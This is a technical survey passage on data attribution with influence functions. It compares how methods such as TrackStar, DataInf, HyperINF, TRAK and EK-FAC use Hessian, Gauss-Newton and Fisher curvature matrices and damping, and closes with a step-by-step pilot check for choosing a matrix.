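Li and colleagues say that TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, uses a damped Gauss-Newton matrix. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, instead describe it as using "a mixed empirical Fisher" combined with a normalisation taken from the Adam optimiser. "Mixed" means that the matrix includes gradients from the query task as well as training gradients, so it depends on more than the training loss.

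The Adam normalisation changes the matrix less than one might expect. Let D be the diagonal matrix that rescales each parameter's gradient. If the rescaled gradients enter both the scores and the matrix, then

g_qᵀD (D·EF·D + λI)⁻¹ D g_m = g_qᵀ (EF + λD⁻²)⁻¹ g_m

so the rescaling affects only the damping. Adam divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, so D⁻² contains those averages, and parameters with large gradients get more damping. The identity is only approximate for TrackStar, because it also projects the gradients to a lower dimension.

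### Observed labels under the name Fisher

DataInf, a method by Kwon and colleagues for models fine-tuned with LoRA (small trainable matrices added to a frozen network), starts from the identity between the Hessian and the Fisher. *HyperINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) restates DataInf's derivation. The identity holds in expectation over labels drawn from the model, but the formula that follows uses gradients for the observed labels, so the matrix that the paper calls the Fisher is the empirical Fisher (EF).

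DataInf doesn't invert this matrix. To avoid a large inversion, it adds damping to each example's outer product, inverts the results separately, and averages the inverses:

(1/N) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/(Nλ)) Σᵢ [ I − gᵢgᵢᵀ / (λ + gᵢᵀgᵢ) ]

DataInf averages inverses, which can give a very different result from inverting the average. Suppose there are 100 training gradients of length 1, all orthogonal, and λ = 0.01. Along any one of them the EF has an eigenvalue of 0.01, so its damped inverse multiplies by 50. DataInf multiplies by 99, close to the 100 that would result from leaving out the matrix and keeping only the damping, so it loses almost all the curvature information. If the 100 gradients were identical, both formulas would multiply by 0.99. DataInf therefore works best when the gradients are similar, and it never shrinks a direction more than the damped EF would.

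Zhou and colleagues object that the bound on DataInf's error grows with the square of the matrix dimension. Their own method, HyperINF, uses an iterative algorithm to invert a single matrix that is smaller than the EF, which they call the generalized Fisher information matrix. The gradient of a LoRA block is a matrix g with d rows and r columns. Flattening g into a vector would give an outer product with rd rows, so they average ggᵀ instead, which has only d rows. With r = 16, ggᵀ takes 0.39% of the memory that the outer product would need.

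The substitution is exact if the columns of g are independent, have the same distribution and average to zero over the model's labels. Zhou and colleagues call these assumptions idealized, and justify the zero average by assuming that training has converged. But the average over the model's own labels is zero at any parameters, whether or not training has converged.

Independence is harder to satisfy. For a single token, the gradient of a LoRA block is the outer product of two vectors, so every column is a multiple of the same vector. Summing over many tokens weakens this dependence, but the columns are still combinations of the same backpropagated gradients.

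HyperINF also drops a factor of 1/r from the matrix. This has the same effect on the ranking as dividing the damping by r, so at r = 16 the effective damping is one sixteenth of its stated value.

### Methods that use the model's own labels

Grosse and colleagues estimate G with EK-FAC. In a summary of their work, appliedAI explains that K-FAC uses labels "predicted by a softmax output", so the matrix approximates F and therefore G.

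Heo and colleagues take the same approach to groups of examples. Choosing G makes the matrix invertible and also lets them use approximations that others developed for the Fisher, because G equals the Fisher for all their losses.

The inverse also depends on the damping term λ, which is added to the matrix's diagonal before inversion. For its small networks, one paper uses λ = 0.01 to estimate the effect of removing groups of training examples and λ = 0.5 to select training data. In directions with little curvature, the two inverses differ by a factor of up to 50.

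Lev and Wilson compute the Fisher by multiplying by the output Hessian instead of sampling labels. They call it "approximate" only because it averages over the training inputs. They use it for stability as well as speed. When they used influence estimates to approximate cross-validation for a network with 30,000 hidden units and almost no weight decay, the estimates followed the test loss with the Fisher but not with the Hessian.

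They also bound the error of using F. Their bound has an additional term, absent from the bound for the Hessian, that grows with the size of the output gradients and vanishes if the model fits every training example perfectly. The proof assumes strongly convex losses, so it doesn't cover ordinary neural networks. Their experiments suggest the estimates can be useful even when the training error is well above zero.

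*RelatIF* needs the model's labels for a different reason. Ordinary influence functions often select mislabelled or unusual examples that affect many predictions at once. *RelatIF* therefore limits how much reweighting an example may change the losses overall. Reweighting example m by ε changes the loss on an example with gradient g by about −ε gᵀF⁻¹g_m. The average square of this change, with labels drawn from the model, is

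ε² g_mᵀF⁻¹ E[ggᵀ] F⁻¹g_m = ε² g_mᵀF⁻¹g_m

because E[ggᵀ] is F. The limit then amounts to dividing each influence estimate by the square root of the example's self-influence. With another matrix in the influence formula, F would not cancel and the expression would be more complicated.

In larger models, LiSSA supplies the Hessian-based estimate in the numerator. The denominator would require a separate LiSSA run for every training example, so it comes from block-diagonal approximations inspired by K-FAC. The ratio can therefore combine two different matrices and is no longer exactly the cosine similarity in the theory.

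The appendix to *RelatIF* remarks that the Fisher and the Hessian "return similar examples" in practice, but it gives no figures. Two of the paper's three models could not have shown much difference, because their logits are linear in the parameters used to compute influence, which makes R zero and F equal to H. One is a logistic regression. The other is a recurrent network that classifies surnames, for which the paper computes influence only for the last layer. Only the convolutional network, with 24,234 parameters, could meaningfully test the remark.

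### Margins instead of losses

Li and colleagues also list *TRAK* among the methods with a Gauss-Newton matrix, but *TRAK* differentiates the margin of a classifier, not its loss. The two gradients point along the same line:

∇ log(p / (1 − p)) = −∇L / (1 − p)

The matrix in *TRAK* is therefore an EF with each example's outer product divided by (1 − p)². An example that the model fits with probability 0.99 gets 10,000 times as much weight as in the EF. For a binary classifier, this matrix is the unweighted JᵀJ, the same as the improved EF of Wu and colleagues. With more than two classes, the labels affect the matrix again, because the observed label determines which margin to differentiate.

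Park and colleagues derive *TRAK* by treating the classifier as a logistic regression on its margin gradients. The GGN matrix of that regression would weight each example by the output Hessian, p(1 − p), but the final formula leaves this weight out. The name "Gauss-Newton" is therefore inexact, though more accurate here than for LoRIF. When people apply *TRAK* to a diffusion model and differentiate the training loss itself, the matrix they invert is the ordinary EF.

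### The methods side by side

| Method | Labels | Differentiated function | Resulting matrix | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RelatIF* | Model's, by definition | Loss | F; in larger models, the Hessian and a block-diagonal approximation | Fisher |
| EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues | Sampled | Loss | F, equal to G | Gauss-Newton or Fisher |
| Approximate Fisher, Lev and Wilson | Not needed | Outputs, with output Hessian | F, equal to G | Approximate Fisher |
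| *TRAK* | Observed | Margin | EF divided by (1 − p)² for each example | Gauss-Newton |
| DataInf | Observed | Loss | Average of single-example inverses | Fisher |
| HyperINF | Observed | Loss | Smaller matrix from unflattened gradients | Generalized Fisher |
| LoGra | Observed | Loss | EF of projected gradients | Gauss-Newton |
| TrackStar | Observed | Loss, rescaled | EF mixed with query gradients | Gauss-Newton or empirical Fisher |
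| LoRIF | Observed | Loss | Low-rank EF of projected gradients | Gauss-Newton |

### What the software computes

Kronfluence, a library for K-FAC and EK-FAC influence functions, uses EK-FAC with sampled labels by default. Setting `use_empirical_fisher` to true switches it to the observed labels. Users write the training loss in a function that receives a flag called `sample`. If the function ignores this flag, the library computes the empirical Fisher even under the default setting.

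In Bergson, the matrix depends on the pipeline the user selects. The ready-made TrackStar pipeline fits an empirical Fisher, and another applies EK-FAC. Users can also change the matrix in a configuration file, with options that include K-FAC, EK-FAC, "autocorrelation" (the average outer product of the gradients) and the identity (which removes curvature). Choosing K-FAC or EK-FAC determines how the library approximates the matrix, but not whether the labels used to compute it come from the data or the model, so users should check that separately.

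The newer library *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) can save gradients during an ordinary training run and compute attributions from them later, "without the model and without another backward pass". The paper calls the preparatory step for K-FAC a "Fisher fit", but saved training gradients are computed from the observed labels, and new labels can't be sampled without the model. In this workflow the fit must therefore approximate the EF. Gradients saved throughout training also come from many different parameter values, so the matrix doesn't describe the curvature at the final parameters alone.

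The library can also capture gradients from any backward pass the user runs. To estimate F, a user could load the final model, sample labels from its predictions and backpropagate the loss for those labels while the capture is active. Computing the scores would still require a separate pass with the observed labels.

An older library from the same group, dattri, computes influence functions with a solver called "explicit" by default, according to TRAIS Lab's *Attributors*. This solver forms and inverts the Hessian of whatever function the user supplies, which is practical only for small models. Users can select a different solver with the argument `ihvp_solver`.

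## How much does the choice of matrix change the attributions?

Replacing one curvature matrix with another sometimes completely changes how training examples rank by influence and sometimes leaves the attributions almost unchanged. Damping explains much of this variation, because a damping value λ that hardly affects one matrix can dominate another.

### The same damping acts differently on different matrices

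The damped inverse multiplies a vector's component along an eigendirection with curvature μ by 1/(μ + λ). Suppose G has two eigenvalues, 1 and 0.01, and the EF has the same eigenvectors but eigenvalues 100 times smaller. A binary classifier that gives every training label a probability of 0.99 would produce nearly this ratio between G and the EF.

| Matrix | Damping λ | Multiplier, steep direction | Multiplier, flat direction | Flat relative to steep |
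|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.01 | 0.99 | 50 | 50 to 1 |
| EF | 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 2 to 1 |
| G | 0.0505, a tenth of the mean eigenvalue | 0.95 | 16.5 | 17 to 1 |
| EF | 0.000505, a tenth of the mean eigenvalue | 95 | 1,650 | 17 to 1 |

Without damping, both matrices would weight the flat direction 100 times as heavily as the other. With λ = 0.01, G still weights it 50 times as heavily, while the EF gives nearly a plain dot product of gradients.

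Even if G and the empirical Fisher (EF) differ only in scale, using the same damping λ for both can reverse a ranking. Suppose G = diag(1, 0.01), the EF is G/100, and λ = 0.01. For a query gradient of (1, 1), the training gradients (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) get scores of 0.99 and 5 with G, but 50 and 9.9 with the EF. A user who saw only these scores might wrongly attribute the reversal to the EF's use of observed labels.

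Setting λ to a fixed fraction of each matrix's mean eigenvalue removes the difference in ranking, as the last two rows show, although the EF scores are still 100 times larger. The mean eigenvalue is easy to compute because it is the trace divided by the number of parameters, and the trace of the EF is the average squared length of the training gradients.

Scaling λ cannot help if the matrices also differ in shape, for example because the EF gives mislabelled examples far more weight than F does. It also doesn't settle which fraction of the mean eigenvalue to use. With the λ of 5 that Klochkov and Liu used for Mistral 7B, no direction can get more than about 1,100 times the weight of the steepest one. If λ were a tenth of the mean eigenvalue they measured, the limit would be about 700 million, and the estimates would be very different, although both choices are called damping.

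### The Hessian and its substitutes without damping

Hong and colleagues used no damping because they thought it would make the comparison between matrices unfair. They trained small networks on Digits, a dataset of 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The networks had tanh activations, which are curved, so the residual term R is nonzero within layers as well as between them. The deepest network had eight layers of 16 units and roughly 3,000 parameters, so its Hessian was small enough to invert exactly.

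For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 models with different seeds on each half. That makes about 5,000 retrained models per setting, with ten times the usual number of seeds, so training noise should lower the LDS much less than usual. They then compared five matrices, which grow steadily cheaper and cruder:

- the Hessian H
- the GGN matrix G
- the block GGN matrix, which sets the curvature between layers to zero
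- EK-FAC
- K-FAC

The LDS generally fell in this order. For the eight-layer network, the steps contributed the following shares of the total fall from H to K-FAC:

| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H to G | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| G to block GGN | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Block GGN to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The negative entry means that EK-FAC did slightly better than the more exact block GGN matrix at 10 epochs.

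The paper's text calls the 72% a drop in percentage points, but each column adds up to 100 apart from rounding, so the figures must be shares of the total drop. The five scores moved closer together late in training, which made the total drop smaller, so 47% of it at 1,000 epochs may be a smaller loss of accuracy than 13% of it at 10 epochs.

Replacing H with G therefore mattered most in a network that had barely trained. This fits the theory, since R usually shrinks as the fit improves. Hong and colleagues also directly measured the size of R relative to H and found that it dropped sharply during training before levelling off.

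Depth and width had less regular effects. At 100 epochs, replacing H with G accounted for 12% of the fall with one layer, 40% with four and 19% with eight, even though R grew steadily relative to H as layers were added. In one-layer networks, the share was 12% with 32 units, 19% with 64 and 14% with 128. According to the theory, R shrinks in very wide networks, but these widths are probably too small to show it.

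### Why a small matrix error can cost a lot of accuracy

At 10 epochs, replacing H with G caused 72% of the fall in LDS but only 3.5% of the approximation error. To measure this error, Hong and colleagues multiply a training gradient v by the substitute's inverse and then by H. The result would equal v if the substitute equaled H, so they define the error as how far the result is from v.

If the substitute M has the same eigenvectors as H but curvature m where H has μ, a direction contributes (μ/m − 1)² to the error, weighted by the squared component of v. This has two consequences:

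- A curvature ten times too small contributes 81, while one ten times too large contributes only 0.81. Matrices that underestimate curvature therefore look much worse than matrices that overestimate it.
- A multiplier that is half its correct size counts equally in steep and flat directions. In an influence estimate, the same relative error matters more in a flat direction, where the multiplier is larger.

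The error measure is a poor guide to which approximation lowers LDS the most. K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues are usually the largest source of error, but they account for less than half of the fall in LDS in every setting (18% to 46%). In several settings, dropping the curvature between layers lowers LDS more. The paper's abstract nevertheless attributes most of the error and most of the loss of influence quality to the eigenvalues.

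### Negative eigenvalues in the best-scoring matrix

Surprisingly, Hong and colleagues used the exact inverse of H except in directions where the eigenvalue was smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude, where they set the multiplier to zero. An eigenvalue of −0.001 therefore got a multiplier of −1,000. Yet H had the highest LDS, even at 10 epochs.

The negative multipliers themselves probably didn't help. If we train by gradient descent with step size η and the curvature stays constant, the recursion for the effect of downweighting an example gives a multiplier after t steps of

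(1 − (1 − ημ)ᵗ) / μ

This is positive whether μ is positive or negative. With η = 0.1, t = 100 and μ = −0.1, it is about 17, while the inverse Hessian gives −10. More likely, R also corrects the positive eigenvalues and the eigenvectors, and these corrections outweigh the wrong signs. The LDS is also not very sensitive to wrong signs, because it sums the scores of half the training set before ranking the subsets. Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero, or making them positive, might have improved the result further.

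The threshold of 0.0001 has the same weakness as a fixed λ. Under cross-entropy, the curvature shrinks as the fit improves, so more directions fall below the threshold. This may account for part of the convergence between the five matrices at 1,000 epochs. Hong and colleagues did not vary the threshold. They also caution that the order of the methods may not hold for larger models, convolutional networks or transformers.

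### What happens to H and G at 600 million parameters

In a large model, the better score of H is of little use if we can't compute H⁻¹g. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, the study of vision-language models that estimated an EF from 32 examples, also tried the raw Hessian over the same roughly 600 million parameters. The conjugate gradient solver used to compute H⁻¹g kept running into negative curvature. The largest influence was 0.19 after 10 iterations, 0.35 after 40 and 3.31 after 160. None of the ten most influential examples after 10 iterations were still in the top ten after 160.

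G has no negative curvature, but the solver's error did not fall reliably for G either, even with substantial damping. In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradients must converge on a positive definite matrix, so the likely causes are a very wide range of eigenvalues and limited numerical precision. Because the solver failed, this result is little evidence of how good the attributions would be if G were inverted accurately.

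The EF had the opposite problem because its damped inverse barely changed the direction of the query gradient. Its rankings were therefore close to those from a plain dot product, which is the main reason the rankings from two separate sets of examples had a Spearman correlation of 0.993. The inverse was also accurate to about one part in a million, so the EF was the best of the three by the usual checks.

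The main experiments used EK-FAC. In small test cases where the target curvature could be computed exactly, EK-FAC had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with it. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how well the unmodified gradient does in the same cases, because the damped EF had a cosine similarity of 0.987 with the unmodified gradient. The comparison also included no retraining, so it can rule out unstable methods but cannot show which matrix gives the best attributions.

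### Observed or sampled labels in a language model

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, the study of how small language models learn grammar, isolates the choice of labels much better. Before their main experiments, the researchers scored 500,000 Wikipedia sentences for their influence on determiner-noun agreement ("this mouse", not "this mice"). They scored them once with the EF and once with the Fisher from sampled labels, both times using EK-FAC fitted on 8,192 sentences.

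The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.998. They shared 97% of their 60,000 highest-scoring sentences, compared with the 12% expected by chance.

The check covered one model and one grammatical skill, and three features of the set-up favour agreement:

- **Scaled damping.** The study set λ to a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue, so a difference in overall scale could not affect the ranking.
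- **A shared factor.** Of the two small matrices that EK-FAC uses for each layer, the one built from the layer's inputs is identical for the EF and F.
- **Normalised scores.** The study divides each score by the square root of the example's self-influence, as *RelatIF* does. With independent gradients and no damping, this cuts the EF's excess influence for an example with p = 0.99 from a factor of about 99 to about 10.

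Good calibration may also have helped, but a correlation this high is still good evidence that the labels matter little for a ranking of this kind.

Retraining showed that the EF ranking was also useful. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena and five models, the researchers removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not directly contain the phenomenon, then retrained from the same initial weights with the same data order. Accuracy on the phenomenon always fell more than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The average extra drop for each phenomenon ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with sampled labels, but the result for determiners would probably have been nearly the same, given the 97% overlap.

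### GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC compared

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the examples with the highest scores contain what the model needed to learn. They removed all sentences with a certain grammatical construction from the training data, then trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. They kept the test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong. A good attribution method should give the removed sentences high scores for these test sentences. They did the same for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland.

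One study compared TrackStar and K-FAC with GradSim, which uses no curvature matrix, on models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Each score was the influence on a correct sentence minus the influence on an almost identical incorrect one.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest. The construction made a bigger difference than the method. Up to 86% of the top ten sentences were relevant for quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars"), but at most 30% were for reflexives ("The boy hurt himself"). BM25, a simple keyword search, scored 100% on reflexives. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten were relevant, and the test used only 52 facts for the main training corpus and 261 for Wikipedia.

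Using some curvature matrix therefore seems better than using none. It is harder to say why K-FAC beat TrackStar on grammar, because the two methods differ in much more than their labels:

| | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the matrix | Observed | Sampled |
| Gradients in the matrix | Training and query | Training only |
| Matrix estimated | After random projection | Before random projection |
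| Structure within a layer | Full matrix of projected gradients | Kronecker product |

TrackStar includes query gradients to reduce the weight of directions that all the queries share. This could help with some questions and hurt with others, regardless of which labels are used to compute the matrix. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with a single seed and tuned only the settings of K-FAC and EK-FAC.

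All three methods scale every gradient to the same length before comparing them, which can favor short texts. For factual queries, 22% of K-FAC's top results on Wikipedia were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." In such a short text, one mention of the right city makes up much of the gradient.

The supplementary tests of K-FAC changed fewer things at once. These are the average percentages of relevant sentences in the top ten, across the four constructions:

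| Version | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, curvature applied before projection | 55.4 | 56.1 |
| K-FAC, curvature applied before projection | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| K-FAC, curvature and projection merged into one step | 52.7 | 54.1 |

Re-estimating the eigenvalues added less than half a point. Increasing the damping tenfold added between 0.7 and 1.4 points, and applying the curvature before the projection instead of merging the two steps added about 2 points. These differences are all small, and the smallest came from the eigenvalue correction, the only one of the three changes that makes the curvature matrix itself more accurate.

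### Influence without a matrix

We could try to estimate influence without a matrix if the trouble lies in inverting one. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by randomly moving the parameters near their trained values and recording how the losses change. If the loss on a training example and the loss on a query tend to rise and fall together, the example has a large influence on the query.

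More precisely, they draw parameters θ from a distribution with density proportional to

exp( − Σᵢ L(f(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ⋆‖² )

so parameters are more likely if they have a low training loss and lie close to the trained ones. The Bayesian influence function is defined through the average query loss under this distribution. Giving example m slightly more weight changes that average at a rate of −Cov(L_m, L_q), the negative covariance of the two losses. Removing the example therefore changes it by about +Cov(L_m, L_q).

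To see how this relates to the usual formula, suppose the training loss is quadratic around a minimum θ⋆. The distribution is then a Gaussian with covariance matrix (NH + γI)⁻¹. If the losses on m and q are also roughly linear over the range of the samples, then

Cov(L_m, L_q) ≈ g_qᵀ(NH + γI)⁻¹g_m = (1/N) g_qᵀ(H + (γ/N)I)⁻¹g_m

This is the damped influence estimate with λ = γ/N. The method therefore approximates the estimate that uses H rather than G, and it includes the residual term without computing it. It also remains well defined when H has negative eigenvalues. The Gaussian approximation can fail in that case, but the distribution itself still exists because the loss has a lower bound and the γ term keeps the parameters near θ⋆.

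Because the covariance uses the real losses, it also includes effects that no matrix can capture. For instance, if a training example's gradient is zero, its estimated influence is zero whatever matrix we choose. But its loss can still vary as the parameters move, so its covariance with the query loss can be positive.

Kreer and colleagues generate the samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each update takes a gradient step on a random batch, pulls the parameters back towards θ⋆ and adds Gaussian noise. For each sample, they run the model on all the relevant training examples and queries and record the losses. The method needs no per-example gradients and works with any differentiable architecture, whereas EK-FAC covers only certain types of layer.

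Kreer and colleagues tested the Bayesian method on CIFAR-10 with a network of about 2 million parameters, repeating the experiment five times. Its LDS was about the same as EK-FAC's, slightly higher on small sets of training examples and slightly lower, within the margin of error, on large ones. Both methods consistently beat TRAK and gradient similarity. On Pythia-14M, a small language model, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC. They attributed this to the difficulty of sampling from the distribution in language models.

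So a method designed to use H did no better overall than one that uses an approximation of G. R may have made little difference in these networks, or sampling errors may have cancelled out the benefit of including it. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations. The distribution also depends on γ and on a temperature that scales the training loss, and there is no established way to choose either. Changing γ changes what the method estimates, just as changing λ does in the ordinary formula.

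Which method is faster depends on the task. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method on CIFAR-10. For the largest Pythia models, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster because it doesn't have to fit a matrix first. With many more queries or training examples, EK-FAC can spread the work of fitting over all of them.

### Why the comparisons disagree

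**Training stage.** In Hong's network, dropping R reduced accuracy much more at 10 epochs than at 1,000. It isn't obvious which result is the better guide to language models. They train for a long time but finish with a substantial loss, so their output gradients stay large. The size of the remaining loss is probably more informative than the number of epochs.

Late in training, G becomes a better substitute for H, but the EF can become a worse substitute for G, because the EF uses the training labels and moves away from F once the model has memorised them. The grammar models were trained for up to 40 epochs, but their influence scores come from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, reached after 14 to 17 epochs.

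Damping makes errors in eigenvalues much smaller than λ matter little. This may be why K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues caused up to 46% of the loss of LDS on Digits but lowered the result by less than half a point in the damped comparison on grammar. The models and evaluation measures also differ, so damping is only one possible reason.

Two matrices can produce similar scores that are both wrong, or very different scores that work about equally well. Sindlinger and colleagues also tried a version of EK-FAC that compresses the query gradients. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those of the other versions, but it found at most 6 percentage points fewer relevant sentences than the best version. That test used only 16 queries per construction.

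Counting relevant sentences is an imperfect measure of influence, because sentences without the target construction can also matter a great deal. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, removing the 60,000 most influential sentences without a superlative quantifier ("at least", "more than") reduced accuracy on such quantifiers from 74.6% to 40.1%. Removing 60,000 random sentences that the filter marked as containing one reduced it only to 71.3%. The comparison is uneven, since it sets the most influential indirect examples against random direct ones, but it shows that a test counting only direct examples would score some influential sentences as mistakes.

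In the example with two eigenvalues, G and the EF produced identical rankings under scaled damping, but their scores differed by a factor of 100. Neither a Spearman correlation of 0.998 nor the LDS would reveal such a difference.

The correlation over a whole dataset can also hide differences among the highest-ranked sentences. In a dataset of 500,000 sentences, most have little influence on any given query, and these largely determine the correlation. Even two rankings that share 97% of their top 60,000 sentences can have completely different top tens.

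### A pilot check

These results don't transfer reliably from one model to another, but users can check the choice of matrix on their own model before scoring a whole dataset. Computing scores takes little compute compared with retraining. In the grammar study, fitting EK-FAC and computing all the influence scores took 190 GPU-hours, while the retraining took about 5,700 on faster GPUs.

1. **Take a small sample.** Choose about 20 typical queries and perhaps 50,000 random training examples. Add some examples that the model fits badly, because the EF and F weight these most differently.

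2. **Fit the same approximation three times.** Fit EK-FAC with sampled labels on one part of the training data, with observed labels on the same part, and with sampled labels on a separate part. The two fits with sampled labels show how much the scores vary through chance alone. Also compute plain dot products as a baseline.

3. **Scale the damping.** Set λ to 0.01, 0.1 and 1 times the mean eigenvalue of each layer, separately for each matrix. If the ranking changes more between these values than between the matrices, λ deserves more attention than the labels.

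4. **Check that the matrix does something.** Compute the cosine similarity between the query gradient g_q and (M + λI)⁻¹g_q. If it is close to 1, the scores are almost plain dot products, and agreement between matrices is meaningless. A smaller λ or more examples in the fit may help.

5. **Compare the results that you will use.** If you plan to read the top 20 examples for each query, measure the overlap in the top 20, query by query. If you plan to delete examples, compare the signs as well. If you need to predict the size of a change, plot one set of scores against the other and look at the slope.

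6. **Estimate the effect of R.** Let v = (G + λI)⁻¹g_q. Software can compute Hv and Gv on the same batch, and their difference is Rv. To first order, using H instead of G would change the score of example m by −(1/N) g_mᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹Rv. EK-FAC can supply an approximate inverse here. If these corrections are small compared with the scores, replacing H with G makes little difference for this query. If they are about as large as the scores, the first-order estimate is unreliable, but R clearly matters.

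7. **Retrain only where the matrices disagree.** If the observed and sampled labels give more different rankings than the two fits with sampled labels do, collect the examples that only one of the rankings places near the top. Retrain once without the examples favoured by the EF, once without an equal number favoured by F, and once without the same number of random examples. Use the same initial weights and data order each time, and repeat with several seeds. The better matrix for this purpose is the one whose examples change the query losses more in the predicted direction. For predictions of size, the same runs also show by what factor to rescale the scores.
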